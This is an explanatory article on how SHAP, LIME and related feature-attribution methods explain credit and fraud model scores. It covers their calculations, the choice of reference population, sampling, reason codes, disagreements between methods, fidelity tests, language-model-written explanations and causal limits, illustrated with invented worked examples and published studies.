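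KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper, estimates the values from a sample of coalitions, using only the model's outputs:

1. Draw a coalition at random.
2. Keep the applicant's own values for the features in it, fill in the others from the reference population, and average the model's outputs. This gives $v(S)$.
3. Repeat for many coalitions.
4. Fit a linear equation that predicts $v(S)$ from which features are in the coalition. The coefficients are the estimated contributions.

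The fit minimises the weighted squared error

$$\sum_S \pi(S)\Big(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big)^2,\qquad \pi(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

The equation must also match the reference value when no feature is known and the actual score when all of them are. In the credit example, that leaves only the two single-feature coalitions to fit. Card use alone adds 10 points and a missed payment alone adds 20, but the coefficients must add up to 60. The two coalitions have equal weight, so the best fit raises each coefficient by 15 points, to 25 and 35. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression always gives the Shapley values if it includes every coalition.

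The weights $\pi(S)$ are largest for very small and very large coalitions, where the effect of a single feature is easiest to isolate. With 23 features, a coalition of one has about 350,000 times the weight of a coalition of 11. There are far more coalitions of 11, though, so their total weight is still about a sixth of the total for coalitions of one.

Because KernelSHAP draws its coalitions at random, a second run on the same applicant can give slightly different contributions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, ran it 250 times on one prediction of a person's income from census data. Nearly all the error was random variation between runs, which a larger sample reduces. Covert and Lee add an estimate of this error and guidance on how many samples to take, both of which the original method lacks. They also reduce the error by pairing each coalition with the set of features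 it leaves out. Their results suggest that the variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of samples, so halving the typical error would take four times as many.

For models made of decision trees, which are common in credit and fraud scoring, TreeSHAP avoids the sampling. It works through each tree once, tracking the share of coalitions of each size that would reach each leaf (end point). By additivity, it then adds up the contributions from the separate trees. For $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves, a maximum depth of $D$ splits and $M$ features, the number of steps falls from the order of $TL2^M$ to $TLD^2$, so it no longer grows exponentially with the number of features. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 input features, in 0.08 seconds.

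TreeSHAP's results are exact only for a chosen definition of what it means for a feature to be unknown. The algorithm offers two definitions, which give different contributions when features are correlated. It is fast enough to explain every case in a portfolio. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) combines such explanations of individual cases into a picture of the whole model.

Fraud systems may use several kinds of model and have only milliseconds to process each transaction. For their overlay experiment, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues trained a second model to predict the contributions directly, and compared its output with KernelSHAP run on a large number of samples. They tried eight definitions of an unknown feature. For six of them, the two methods gave the same most influential feature in 80% to 90% of cases, and for the other two, in 63% and 53%. Even at 80%, one chart in five would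 start with a different feature than if it had been made with the slower KernelSHAP calculation, and an analyst couldn't tell which charts those were.

Treating related features as one also saves time. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* groups 21 HELOC fields into six blocks, such as late payments and card debt. Six blocks have only 64 coalitions, so the study could calculate exact values against each reference applicant.

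### LIME

LIME doesn't start from a rule for dividing a score. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, reasoned that a complicated model may behave almost like a straight line in the neighbourhood of one case, and that a person can read the line. For the motor claim that scored 0.71, LIME would proceed as follows:

1. **Perturb.** Create several thousand altered versions of the claim, for example with an accident on day 90 instead of day 23, or a report after one day instead of nine.
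2. **Score.** Run each version through the fraud model.
3. **Weight by proximity.** Give each version a weight of $e^{-D^2/\sigma^2}$, where $D$ is its distance from the real claim and $\sigma$ is the kernel width. Close versions count for more.
4. **Select features.** Use Lasso, a form of regression that drops weak predictors, to choose the $K$ features that best predict the scores.
5. **Fit.** Run an ordinary weighted regression on those features. The coefficients are the explanation.

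The user has to choose the number of versions, the distance measure, the kernel width, $K$, and how to describe the features to the reader. For example, "reported more than a week late" may be easier to understand than a coefficient per day. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 versions to explain a model of 1,000 trees in under three seconds on a laptop.

The credit example shows how much the kernel width can matter. Let LIME use the four combinations of card use and missed payment as its sample, and let $D^2$ be the number of features that differ from the applicant's. The regression then gives:

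| Kernel width | Weight for card use | Weight for missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39.5 | 49.5 |
| 1 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 35.8 |

With a wide kernel, all four combinations count almost equally and the weights are close to the Shapley values. With a narrow kernel, LIME mostly compares the applicant with people who have just one of the two problems. Each weight then approaches how much the score would fall if only that problem were removed, which is 40 for one and 50 for the other. The weights add up to about 89, well over the actual difference of 60. But the narrow kernel would have been much more useful to the analyst who found the wrongly recorded payment, since subtracting the payment's weight of 49.5 from the score of 70 gives 20.5, close to the true corrected score of 20.

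KernelSHAP fits the same kind of regression as LIME but weights the samples differently. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's usual settings are rules of thumb and don't generally produce Shapley values, so LIME's feature weights may not add up to the difference between the score and a reference value.

Random sampling affects LIME as well, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's explanations have several sources of uncertainty. A larger sample won't help if the model's output curves sharply even close to the case, because no straight line will fit. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the line fits the altered versions of the case and showing the user the result, which seems a sensible minimum for an overlay. Nair and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a lender explaining a credit rejection may want to compare the applicant with an approved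 one, and the two can be too different for one local line to cover both.

### Points, dollars and log-odds

A contribution has the same units as the output the software explains, and the same model can have several possible outputs. In an invented example, an insurer starts with a base motor premium of $400 and multiplies it by 1.5 for a young driver and by 1.2 for an urban address. A young driver in a city pays $400 × 1.5 × 1.2 = $720.

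In dollars, the two features interact. Youth adds $200 if it comes first and $240 if it comes after the address, and the address adds $80 or $120. The Shapley values are the averages, $220 and $100, which add up to the extra $320. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition and the order makes no difference:

$$\ln 1.5 = 0.405 \qquad \ln 1.2 = 0.182 \qquad \ln\frac{720}{400}=0.588$$

The sum differs from 0.588 only by rounding. Both sets of figures are correct. The log contributions can be converted back into the insurer's own multipliers, since $e^{0.405}$ is 1.5, but 0.405 is not a dollar amount or a 40.5% increase. The dollar figures are easier to read, but they vary between young drivers. Being young contributes $220 here and would contribute $200 at a rural address.

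Credit models present the same problem. Many of them calculate the log-odds of default, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of default, and then convert the result to a probability. For example, Applicant 1272's probability of 0.69 corresponds to log-odds of 0.80. Nair and colleagues prefer to explain log-odds because lenders usually fit their models on that scale and the models tend to be simpler on it.

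A log-odds contribution is not a number of percentage points. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* gives the example of a risk that rises from 10% to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25, and the logarithm of 2.25 is 0.81. The same 0.81 has very different effects on other borrowers:

| Risk without the contribution | Risk with +0.81 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
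| 1% | 2.2% | 1.2 points |
| 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| 50% | 69% | 19 points |

Two applicants can therefore have equally long bars for card use even though card use raises one applicant's estimated risk by 1.2 percentage points and the other's by 19. An analyst can compare bars within one chart, but needs to know the applicant's overall risk to judge what a bar means for the loan.

An overlay that converts the chart's starting value from log-odds to a probability and labels it "average risk" can also be wrong by a wide margin. Suppose the reference population consists of two borrowers with log-odds of 0 and 4, or risks of 50% and 98%. The chart starts at their average log-odds of 2, which converts to 88%, but their average risk is only 74%.

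Software can calculate contributions to the probability directly, in percentage points that add up to the difference in risk. This creates interactions that the log-odds scale doesn't have, just as the dollar scale did for the premium, and the chart divides them among the features without showing them separately. Percentage points are probably still the better choice for an analyst comparing a contribution with a cut-off such as 20%. Developers should label the chart with the scale they used.

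### From contributions to reason codes

Many overlays and most letters to applicants use phrases instead of numbers. To produce them, the software usually takes the features that counted against the applicant, sorts them by contribution, keeps the first few and looks up a standard phrase for each. Here is an invented applicant whose log-odds are 1.40 above the reference:

| Feature | Contribution | Reason code |
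|---|---|---|
| Missed payment in the past year | +0.60 | Recent missed payment |
| Card balance as share of limit | +0.35 | Card balances high relative to limits |
| Requests for credit, last six months | +0.30 | Many recent requests for credit |
| Average age of accounts | +0.25 | Short credit history |
| Number of cards close to their limit | +0.24 | |
| Balance on fixed-payment loans | +0.20 | |
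| Accounts in good standing | −0.32 | |
| No bankruptcies or court judgments | −0.22 | |

The four phrases carry no numbers, so they look equally important, although the missed payment contributed more than twice as much as the short history. The reader also can't see that the fifth feature missed the list by 0.01, a gap so small that another run of KernelSHAP could easily reverse the order.

Two features here reflect heavy card use, card balances and cards close to their limit. Together they contribute 0.59, almost as much as the missed payment, but the list ranks card balances a distant second and omits cards close to their limit. A developer who splits one problem across several features can push it down the list or off it. Grouping the features first avoids this, but the lender then has to decide which field to name. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*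 points out, a large contribution from a card-debt group doesn't show whether the problem is a high balance, a low limit or a high ratio of balance to limit. Adding up the features' separate contributions afterwards only approximates the group's contribution, because the Shapley value of a group generally differs from the sum of its members' values.

For US lenders, the number of factors listed has legal consequences. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) quotes the official commentary on Regulation B, the rule that governs rejection notices. Under the commentary, a lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason for the rejection. Contributions rank the factors, but the calculation doesn't determine which ones are principal reasons. Someone has to choose a cutoff, which may fall between contributions as close as 0.25 and 0.24.

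The phrases also leave out everything in the applicant's favour. In the example, the good accounts and the clean court record lowered the log-odds by 0.54, so the four listed reasons add up to 1.50, more than the total difference of 1.40. A single feature's contribution can also exceed the total. In a simulation in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, late payments contributed 1.87 to one applicant's total difference of 1.76, which an overlay that used shares would show as 106%.

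A loan officer deciding whether to override a rejection needs to see the favourable features as much as the unfavourable ones. Adding a single bar for "all other features" to the top four does little to show them. In the example, that bar would be −0.10, which looks negligible because it combines +0.44 from two more unfavourable features with −0.54 from two favourable ones. Using a separate bar for each direction would take up hardly any more of the screen.

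## Why do explanations of the same decision disagree, and how can one be checked?

A contribution chart depends on choices that the analyst can't see: which cases to compare the applicant with, how to fill in features that are not yet revealed, which explanation method to run and how to code the data. Changing any of these can reorder the bars or reverse their signs, even when the score stays the same.

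### The reference population

Take the earlier linear score, which rises by 0.4 points for every percentage point of card limit in use and by 3 points for every recent request for credit. Another invented applicant uses 28% of the limit and has made five requests, which gives a score of 26.2. The contributions depend on the comparison:

| Compared with | Card use | Requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
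| All applicants (average 35%, 1.5 requests) | −2.8 | +10.5 | +7.7 |
| Approved applicants (average 20%, 0.5 requests) | +3.2 | +13.5 | +16.7 |
| A baseline of zero for both features | +11.2 | +15.0 | +26.2 |

Card use counts in the applicant's favour in the first row and against the applicant in the second, because 28% is less than most applicants use but more than approved applicants use. Both rows are correct. The first explains why this applicant looks riskier than a typical one, and the second explains why the applicant falls short of those the lender accepts. An officer looking for reasons to override the rejection might cite the moderate card use after seeing the first explanation, but not after seeing the second.

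The third row is less useful because it measures from zero. Nobody in this example has a negative balance or a negative number of requests, so neither feature can ever count in anyone's favour. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including one with a zero baseline, and its rankings did not match those of versions that sample real cases. FinRegLab thinks the choice of reference can matter as much as the choice of method. An overlay could at least name the reference in the chart's title.

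### Features that move together

Suppose two credit bureaus each flag past defaults. The flags always agree, and half of all borrowers have both. The lender's model uses only bureau A's flag, scoring borrowers 100 if they have it and 0 if they don't, so the average score is 50. For a borrower with both flags, there are 50 points above the average for an explanation to divide.

Marginal sampling fills in an unrevealed feature with values from the whole reference population, whatever the known features are. Conditional sampling uses only cases that match the known features. The expected scores are:

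| Flags known | Marginal sampling | Conditional sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 50 | 50 |
| A only | 100 | 100 |
| B only | 50 | 100 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

The two methods differ when only B is known. Every borrower with B's flag also has A's, so the expected score under conditional sampling is already 100. Averaged over the two orders, A gets 50 points and B gets none under marginal sampling, while each gets 25 under conditional sampling.

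Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) described this as a choice between being "true to the model" and being "true to the data". The argument for marginal sampling is that the model does not use B's flag. If the chart gave B's flag 25 points, an analyst who found that bureau B had recorded the default by mistake would expect a correction to lower the score, but the score would stay the same.

The objection to marginal sampling is that it runs the model on borrowers who can't exist, with one flag and not the other. That does no harm here, but in a full credit report it can produce a 22-year-old with 30 years of credit history. No such person appears in the training data, so a complex model's output may be arbitrary. The result of marginal sampling also depends on which flag the developer happened to use. The developer could have trained the model on B's flag instead and obtained the same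 score for every real borrower. Marginal sampling would then give all 50 points to B, while conditional sampling would still give 25 to each.

Chen and colleagues concluded that the right choice depends on the application, and used credit scoring as an example where an explanation should describe the model. That seems right for an analyst who wants to know whether an incorrect field affected a score. Conditional sampling is also harder to do. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared fast and slow calculations, it was one of the two versions that matched least well.

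Features in lenders' data are rarely perfect duplicates, but internal ratings come close to duplicating other features. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) built credit models from a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications. The loan's interest rate and the record of a past default were among the strongest risk factors in a logistic regression. In a more accurate model that combined five other models, SHAP ranked them only 12th and 16th out of 17, while the lender's own loan grade ranked second. Pratama and Tseng interpret the grade as already summarising the other two features. A SHAP chart for the combined model would therefore show little contribution from a past default, even if the default caused the poor grade.

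### SHAP and LIME on the same model

Krishna, Han and colleagues named conflicts between explanations "the disagreement problem" in 2022, and found that practitioners often settled them with ad hoc rules of thumb. Pratama and Tseng's results include a conflict between SHAP and LIME on a current credit model. They ranked the combined model's features by average importance, using 100 applications for SHAP and 50 for LIME.

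The two methods shared eight of their top ten features but only one of their top three. LIME ranked owning a home first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. SHAP's top feature, the loan amount as a share of income, was third for LIME. The eight shared features form 28 pairs, and the methods put 20 of these in the same order and eight in opposite orders. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders, was therefore 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1. With so few features, that much agreement could easily arise by chance (p = 0.18).

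Some of the difference may come from the unequal samples. But LIME and SHAP also measure different things, so their rankings can differ even if both are correct.

Pratama and Tseng's system averaged the two sets of results and passed on the top four features. They now regard this as a mistake, since averaging two conflicting rankings doesn't produce a consensus. They suggest combining the sets of features instead, for example by keeping those that both methods select and weighting them equally. The overlay would then lose the ranking, but the methods disagreed on the ranking anyway.

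### Coding and retraining

Before training, a developer decides whether to give the model an applicant's exact age or an age band. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested how this choice affects explanations, using census records of 46,144 people in Virginia and a tree-based model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. They divided age into bands of equal width or bands with equal numbers of people, trained a new model for each version, and compared the SHAP rankings with those from exact ages.

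For some people, age moved up to 20 places in the ranking. This was possible with only eight features because the coding splits categories such as occupation into many columns, each with its own rank. Where age had ranked first, it often dropped three to five places. Age generally became less important when it was divided into fewer bands. The average contribution of race also fell when the researchers kept one group separate and merged all the others, whichever group they kept.

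Each version used a newly trained model, so these shifts don't show that SHAP described any of the models incorrectly. A model given only "under 50" gets less information from age than one given the exact value, 30. But the person's circumstances are the same in both cases, and an analyst might take a low bar to mean that age hardly matters to the prediction when the developer has only made age less informative. The developer can therefore influence what an explainer reports, so reviewers should ask how the developer prepared the features.

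Even with identical coding, retraining changes the rankings. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 tree-based models on 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed. The models separated defaulters from other customers almost equally well, with an AUROC (the probability of scoring a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter) between 0.774 and 0.781. For each model, Lin and Wang ranked the 79 feature columns by the sum of their absolute SHAP contributions over all accounts.

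They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W:

$$W=\frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of features, and $S$ is the sum of squared differences between each feature's total rank and the average total. W is 0 if the totals are all equal and 1 if every model gives the same ranking. The result was 0.9775, which sounds like near-perfect stability, but it conceals large differences between features:

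| Feature | Ranks across the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Payment two months late in September | 2nd in 93, 1st in 4, 3rd in 3 |
| Amount paid in September | Between 3rd and 7th; in the top four in 78 |
| Amount paid in August | Between 4th and 9th |
| Use of revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Payment eight months late in April | Last in all 100 |

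Stability at the bottom of the ranking is easy to achieve. Only two of the 30,000 accounts were eight months late in April, so that column could hardly matter to any model, and columns like it raise W. The top two places are also stable, but the order starts to vary around fourth place, which is where many lists of reason codes end. These rankings cover the whole portfolio, and the order for a single applicant could vary more. A lender that retrains its model every quarter might therefore give two similar applicants different fourth reasons without having changed its policy or its data.

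### Testing an explanation

Fidelity is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. A deletion test measures it by replacing an applicant's features with reference values, starting with the feature the explanation ranks highest, and recording the model's output after each step. If the ranking is good, the output should move quickly towards the model's output for the reference values. An insertion test starts from the reference values and adds the applicant's values in the same order.

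The earlier applicant had a score of 70, with contributions of 25 from high card use and 35 from a missed payment. Removing the missed payment first takes the score from 70 to 20 and then to 10. Removing card use first takes it from 70 to 30 and then to 10. The score falls faster in the first order, so the test supports ranking the missed payment above card use. But the test doesn't measure the size of the contributions, so an explanation that gave the missed payment 59 points and card use one would get the same result.

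Oliveira e Silva and colleagues used a version based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the outcome and is highest at a probability of 50%. With $H_k$ as the entropy after removing the $k$ highest-ranked of $d$ features, the result is

$$1-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\frac{H_k-H_0}{H_d-H_0}$$

If removing the first feature eliminates all the model's confidence, every fraction is 1 and the result is 0, the ideal. The zero baseline did best on this test, scoring 0.11 against 0.16 for marginal sampling, but that gap is small given how much the results varied between datasets and models. On the insertion test, where higher is better, the best version scored 0.95, against 0.75 for marginal sampling. This version compares a case only with others that received a chosen output, for example a rejected applicant with approved ones. However, its contributions also changed the most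 when the inputs changed slightly.

No version won every test, and the tests themselves depend on how the software fills in a removed feature. In the example with two default flags, removing A's flag under marginal sampling lowers the expected score from 100 to 50. Under conditional sampling the score stays at 100, because B's flag still reveals what A's was. A deletion test therefore can't settle the argument between the two kinds of sampling. (Whether good results on such tests make a chart more useful to analysts is a separate matter.)

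A stability test changes the inputs slightly and checks whether the contributions change much. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues divide the change in the contributions by the change in the score. This matters because an accurate explanation of an erratic model ought to be erratic too. For example, changing the inputs to Pratama and Tseng's combined model by about 1% moved the estimated probability of default by an average of 7.8 percentage points, and in one case by 33. A chart of contributions that stayed the same despite those changes would have been misleading. Software that gave everyone the same four reasons would pass any stability test, so passing one doesn't show that an explanation is accurate.

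Pratama and Tseng also looked at how often a feature's contribution had the same sign for different applicants. For income, the more common sign appeared in only 53% of cases, which they compare to a coin flip and treat as evidence of instability. That doesn't follow, because the signs can split evenly even when income has a consistent effect. If higher income steadily lowers risk, applicants with above-average incomes get a negative contribution and those with below-average incomes a positive one, so the split will be about even if about half of applicants earn more than the average. Opposite signs for applicants with similar incomes and otherwise similar records would be more worrying.

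The most direct check is to run the explainer on a model whose workings are already known. A lender could use the linear score from the start of this section, since its contributions can be worked out by hand. If the chart shows +2.8 for card use instead of −2.8, the software may be explaining the probability of repayment instead of default. If it shows 10.5 beside the wrong feature, someone has probably mixed up the columns. The check would catch errors like these, which could otherwise affect every chart the lender produces. Passing it doesn't guarantee accuracy on a complicated model, where sampling errors and interactions are larger. Even full knowledge of a model doesn't always produce one right answer, as the two default flags show.

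### The FinRegLab and Stanford evaluation

Most of the tests above come from researchers comparing methods on public data. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023), a joint project of FinRegLab and Stanford's business school, tested commercial products on credit bureau data. Seven companies took part: Arthur, H2O.ai, Fiddler, RelationalAI, SolasAI, Stratyfy and Zest AI. The research team added open-source tools. JPMorgan Chase, the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth and Flourish Ventures funded the work.

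The team trained four models on a representative sample of US consumers from 2009 to 2017, and every company had to explain all four: a logistic regression, a small neural network with a few features, and a tree-based model and a larger neural network that each used hundreds of features. Four companies also contributed models of their own. The tools had to identify the features behind individual rejections, differences in outcomes between groups such as racial groups, and each model's overall behaviour, including how it changed on later data.

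Nobody knew the true drivers of these models' outputs, so the researchers needed another standard. For individual rejections, they used two tests of fidelity:

1. **Similar applicants.** Find other applicants who have similar values for the features that the tool identified. If those features really drove the rejection, the model should tend to reject these people as well.
2. **Favourable changes.** Change the identified features in the applicant's favour and run the model again. The predicted probability of default should fall further than it does after the same kind of change to randomly chosen features, or to features closely correlated with the identified ones.

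Beating random features is easy when a model has hundreds of features, most of which barely matter. Beating closely correlated features is much harder, since they carry nearly the same information. Some tools beat both, but others did no better than correlated features, or even random ones, so a lender that used them could have sent out reasons hardly better than ones picked at random. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider for the complex models.

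The researchers then checked whether the tools agreed with one another. High-fidelity tools mostly agreed, especially once the researchers allowed for correlations between features. On complex models, most of the remaining disagreement was between closely related features. For example, one tool might select mortgage payments 30 days late and another might select those 60 days late, but this conflict disappeared when the researchers grouped both under mortgage delinquency. Low-fidelity tools were more likely to conflict, which suggests that serious disagreement is a useful warning of low fidelity.

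The tools for studying group differences identified features that accounted for a sizeable part of the disparities. But when the researchers followed companies' advice and dropped a few of the features that contributed most, fairness didn't improve significantly and the models became significantly less accurate. Automated searches that considered fairness and accuracy together during training found better alternatives. Some tools could also account for much of the change in a model's behaviour on later data, but others again did no better than random features, and no tool was best at everything.

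Blattner and colleagues note three limits to these results. Their models had not gone through the repeated testing and revision that a lender's would. The data provider had masked many feature descriptions, so the team couldn't test whether the tools turned features into suitable reason codes. And because the true drivers were unknown, the team could show that one set of features did better than another, but not that it was the right set. Vendors have also had three years to change their products, so the results may no longer hold, but a lender can still apply both fidelity tests to its own model without anyone's permission.

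### When a language model writes the explanation

Some developers pass the feature contributions to a large language model and ask it to write a few sentences for the analyst. This adds another step at which the explanation can depart from the model being explained. Pratama and Tseng tried it with Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft that dates from 2023. Their prompt contained the predicted risk, the applicant's details and the four features with the largest combined SHAP and LIME results, each with its sign. On average, the top four features accounted for 72% of the total size of the SHAP contributions, so the prompt left out more than a quarter of that total.

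They examined one case closely. A 34-year-old tenant with an income of $92,000 had asked to borrow $92,000 for a business venture, and the credit model estimated a 94% risk of default. The obvious problem was a loan as large as a year's income, and the loan amount had by far the largest contribution, +0.33. The generated text never mentioned it. Instead it blamed age, income, home ownership and the purpose of the loan. Home ownership did raise the estimated risk, but the calculations showed that the other three had lowered it:

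| Feature | Contribution | Generated text |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | +0.33 | Not mentioned |
| Loan for a business venture | −0.07 | Raises risk |
| Income | −0.06 | Raises risk |
| Age | −0.01 | Raises risk |

Age was not among the four features supplied with a sign, so the language model made up its effect rather than reversing a supplied sign. Pratama and Tseng suspect that the model's output reflected general assumptions about credit, such as that new ventures are risky. This could explain the errors about age and the venture, but not the one about income, since an assumption that high earners are safer would have produced the right answer.

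This is a single case from a small, dated language model, and Pratama and Tseng say it can't establish how often such errors occur. In *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained a logistic regression and a tree-based model on 39,239 LendingClub loans with 24 features, then selected 500 cases for each, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions of each kind.

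When the prompt included the ranking of features, the language models made only one error copying it in 3,000 outputs, changing "past 2 years" to "past 2 months" in a feature's name. But the task was to return a ranked list, with no prose and no statement of whether a feature raised or lowered risk, so the kind of error that Pratama and Tseng found could not have appeared.

The language models did far worse when they had to work out the ranking themselves from the applicant's details and the predicted risk. The table shows the average share of the true top four features that they named:

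| Credit model | No worked examples | Two worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 6% to 20% | 18% to 52% |
| Tree-based model | 10% to 23% | 20% to 38% |

Choosing four of the 24 features at random would get 17% right on average, so without examples, some of the language models did worse than chance. Newer models have since surpassed all three, and one of them would probably write more reliable prose from a list of contributions. It would still have difficulty guessing the list, because one application and one score don't contain enough information to reconstruct how a lender's model weighs 24 features. A plausible explanation of why people default doesn't show how this model calculated its score.

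Software should therefore calculate the contributions first and use the language model only to put them into words. Pratama and Tseng propose three checks on the resulting text:

- **Membership:** every feature in the text was among those supplied.
- **Direction:** the text describes each feature as raising or lowering risk in accordance with its sign.
- **Coverage:** the text mentions the feature with the largest contribution.

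Their example fails all three checks. If a text fails, the overlay can use fixed phrases instead. Pratama and Tseng say the checks are automatic and need few resources, which is most true of membership and coverage. Direction is harder to check in free prose, where a sentence might say that a high income "does little to offset" a large loan. A developer could avoid this problem by having ordinary software write the feature names and directions and letting the language model write only the connecting words, but a fixed template would then do nearly the same job.

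## Does a large contribution show the cause of a decision?

A contribution chart can describe a model accurately and still not explain why something happened, because "why" can refer to the model, the institution or the outside world. In the invented motor claim, the accident happened 23 days after the policy began, and that interval contributed +0.24 to a fraud score of 0.71.

| Question | What determines the answer | The motor claim |
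|---|---|---|
| What moved the model's output? | The model and the reference population | The 23 days added 0.24, compared with the average claim |
| What produced the insurer's decision? | Cut-offs, policy rules, scores from other systems, people | The insurer refers every claim above 0.60 |
| What makes a claim fraudulent? | What the policyholder did and intended | Perhaps the driver planned the claim before buying the policy, or perhaps the claim is honest |

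A feature's contribution describes only its effect on the model's output. If there was a fraud, the short gap between buying the policy and claiming was a result of the plan to commit it, not a cause, because someone who buys a policy to make a false claim tends to claim early. A model can still use the gap to predict fraud, since prediction needs only a correlation.

### Inputs as causes of the output

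*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives contributions a causal meaning by separating an applicant's real circumstances from the numbers entered into the model. Real card use may depend on income and may affect late payments. The number in the card-use field affects only the model's output, and anyone with access to the software can change it without changing the other fields.

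They express this with the *do* notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which $do(X=x)$ means setting a variable to $x$, as opposed to observing that it has that value. For a set $S$ of inputs,

$$E[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=E[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

Here $Y$ is the model's output and $X_{\bar S}$ are the remaining inputs, which marginal sampling fills in. Lundberg and Lee proposed conditional sampling in theory but used marginal sampling as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation is the right definition and that attempts to improve it make it worse. With conditional sampling, a feature that the model ignores can receive a contribution, as in the earlier example of two default flags. The dummy axiom doesn't prevent this because it applies to the coalition values $v$, which can depend on a feature that the model doesn't use.

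This gives contributions a precise but narrow causal meaning. Janzing and colleagues stress that $Y$ is the output of a technical system, not a property of the outside world. The 0.24 is therefore consistent with any explanation of why people commit fraud.

### The same contribution from opposite models

Even a question about the model can be one that a contribution doesn't answer. Suppose an analyst sees a contribution of +20 for card use and infers that the score rises with card use, at least near this applicant's 57%. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that in general the inference is no better than a guess. The theorem has five premises:

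1. **The method is complete.** This is the efficiency axiom under another name.
2. **The method is linear.** If the model is a sum of separate curves, one for each feature, then a feature's contribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP satisfies both this condition and completeness.
3. **The reference population extends beyond the neighbourhood of interest.** Some reference cases have values of the feature outside the range that the analyst is asking about.
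4. **The class of possible models is rich.** It includes models that behave in any way the analyst might want to test near the applicant's value and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.
5. **The analyst has only the contributions for this case.** The analyst may use them in any way, including with a random element.

The analyst wants to distinguish two behaviours, such as a score that rises with card use near 57% and one that falls. Specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer for any model with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is the same for the second. The theorem states that

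$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½, so the contributions guarantee nothing better.

The proof constructs models that give a feature the same contribution but differ in exactly the behaviour being tested. In an invented example, a model's only feature is the share of the card limit used, and half the reference population uses 20% while the other half uses 80%. By completeness, the feature's contribution is the applicant's score minus the average of the scores at 20% and 80%.

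| Model | Score near 57% | Score at 57% | At 20% | At 80% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises with card use | 40 | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| B | Falls with card use | 40 | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| C | Rises with card use | 40 | 50 | 70 | −20 |

Models A and B have the same contribution but slope in opposite directions. Models A and C can be identical near the applicant and still have contributions of opposite sign, because the contribution depends on scores far from 57%.

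The guarantee requires the analyst's method to work for every model in the class, but training might rarely produce the models on which it fails. Bilodeau and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the problem is more common than that. They prove that, for a family of simple one-feature curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of the contribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval, and tested whether contributions revealed the effect of small changes to a feature. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and simple gradients, which measure the slope at the case being explained, sometimes did much better on tabular data.

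The theorem leaves several ways out. For a linear model, the contributions do reveal the direction of each effect. A lender can also restrict the class of models, for example by requiring that risk never falls as card use rises, which rules out model B. The data dictionary for the HELOC records suggests such constraints for most of the 23 features. But then the analyst knows the direction from the constraint and doesn't need the chart. (The constraints need checking too. As AI Explainability 360 reproduces the dictionary, risk is supposed to fall as a borrower accumulates accounts that were ever 60 days late, which looks like a mistake.)

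The alternative is to run the model repeatedly with different input values and compare the results. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to find out, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a sufficiently smooth model responds to small changes in ten features. Their SHAP settings, 500 coalitions and 100 reference cases, imply about 50,000 runs for each explanation. For a specific question about the model's behaviour near a case, testing the model directly can take fewer runs and give a more reliable answer than SHAP.

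### Objections to the Shapley value itself

Another objection is to the averaging over coalitions. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a model that multiplies together independent features, each with an average of zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected output is zero. The whole output is credited to whichever feature is revealed last, and averaging over every order gives each feature an equal share. With values of 1, 2 and 10, the output is 20 and each feature gets 6.67. An analyst couldn't tell from these contributions which value was unusually large. Kumar and colleagues accept that Shapley values match most people's intuitions for models that add up separate effects, but object to treating them as suitable for every model.

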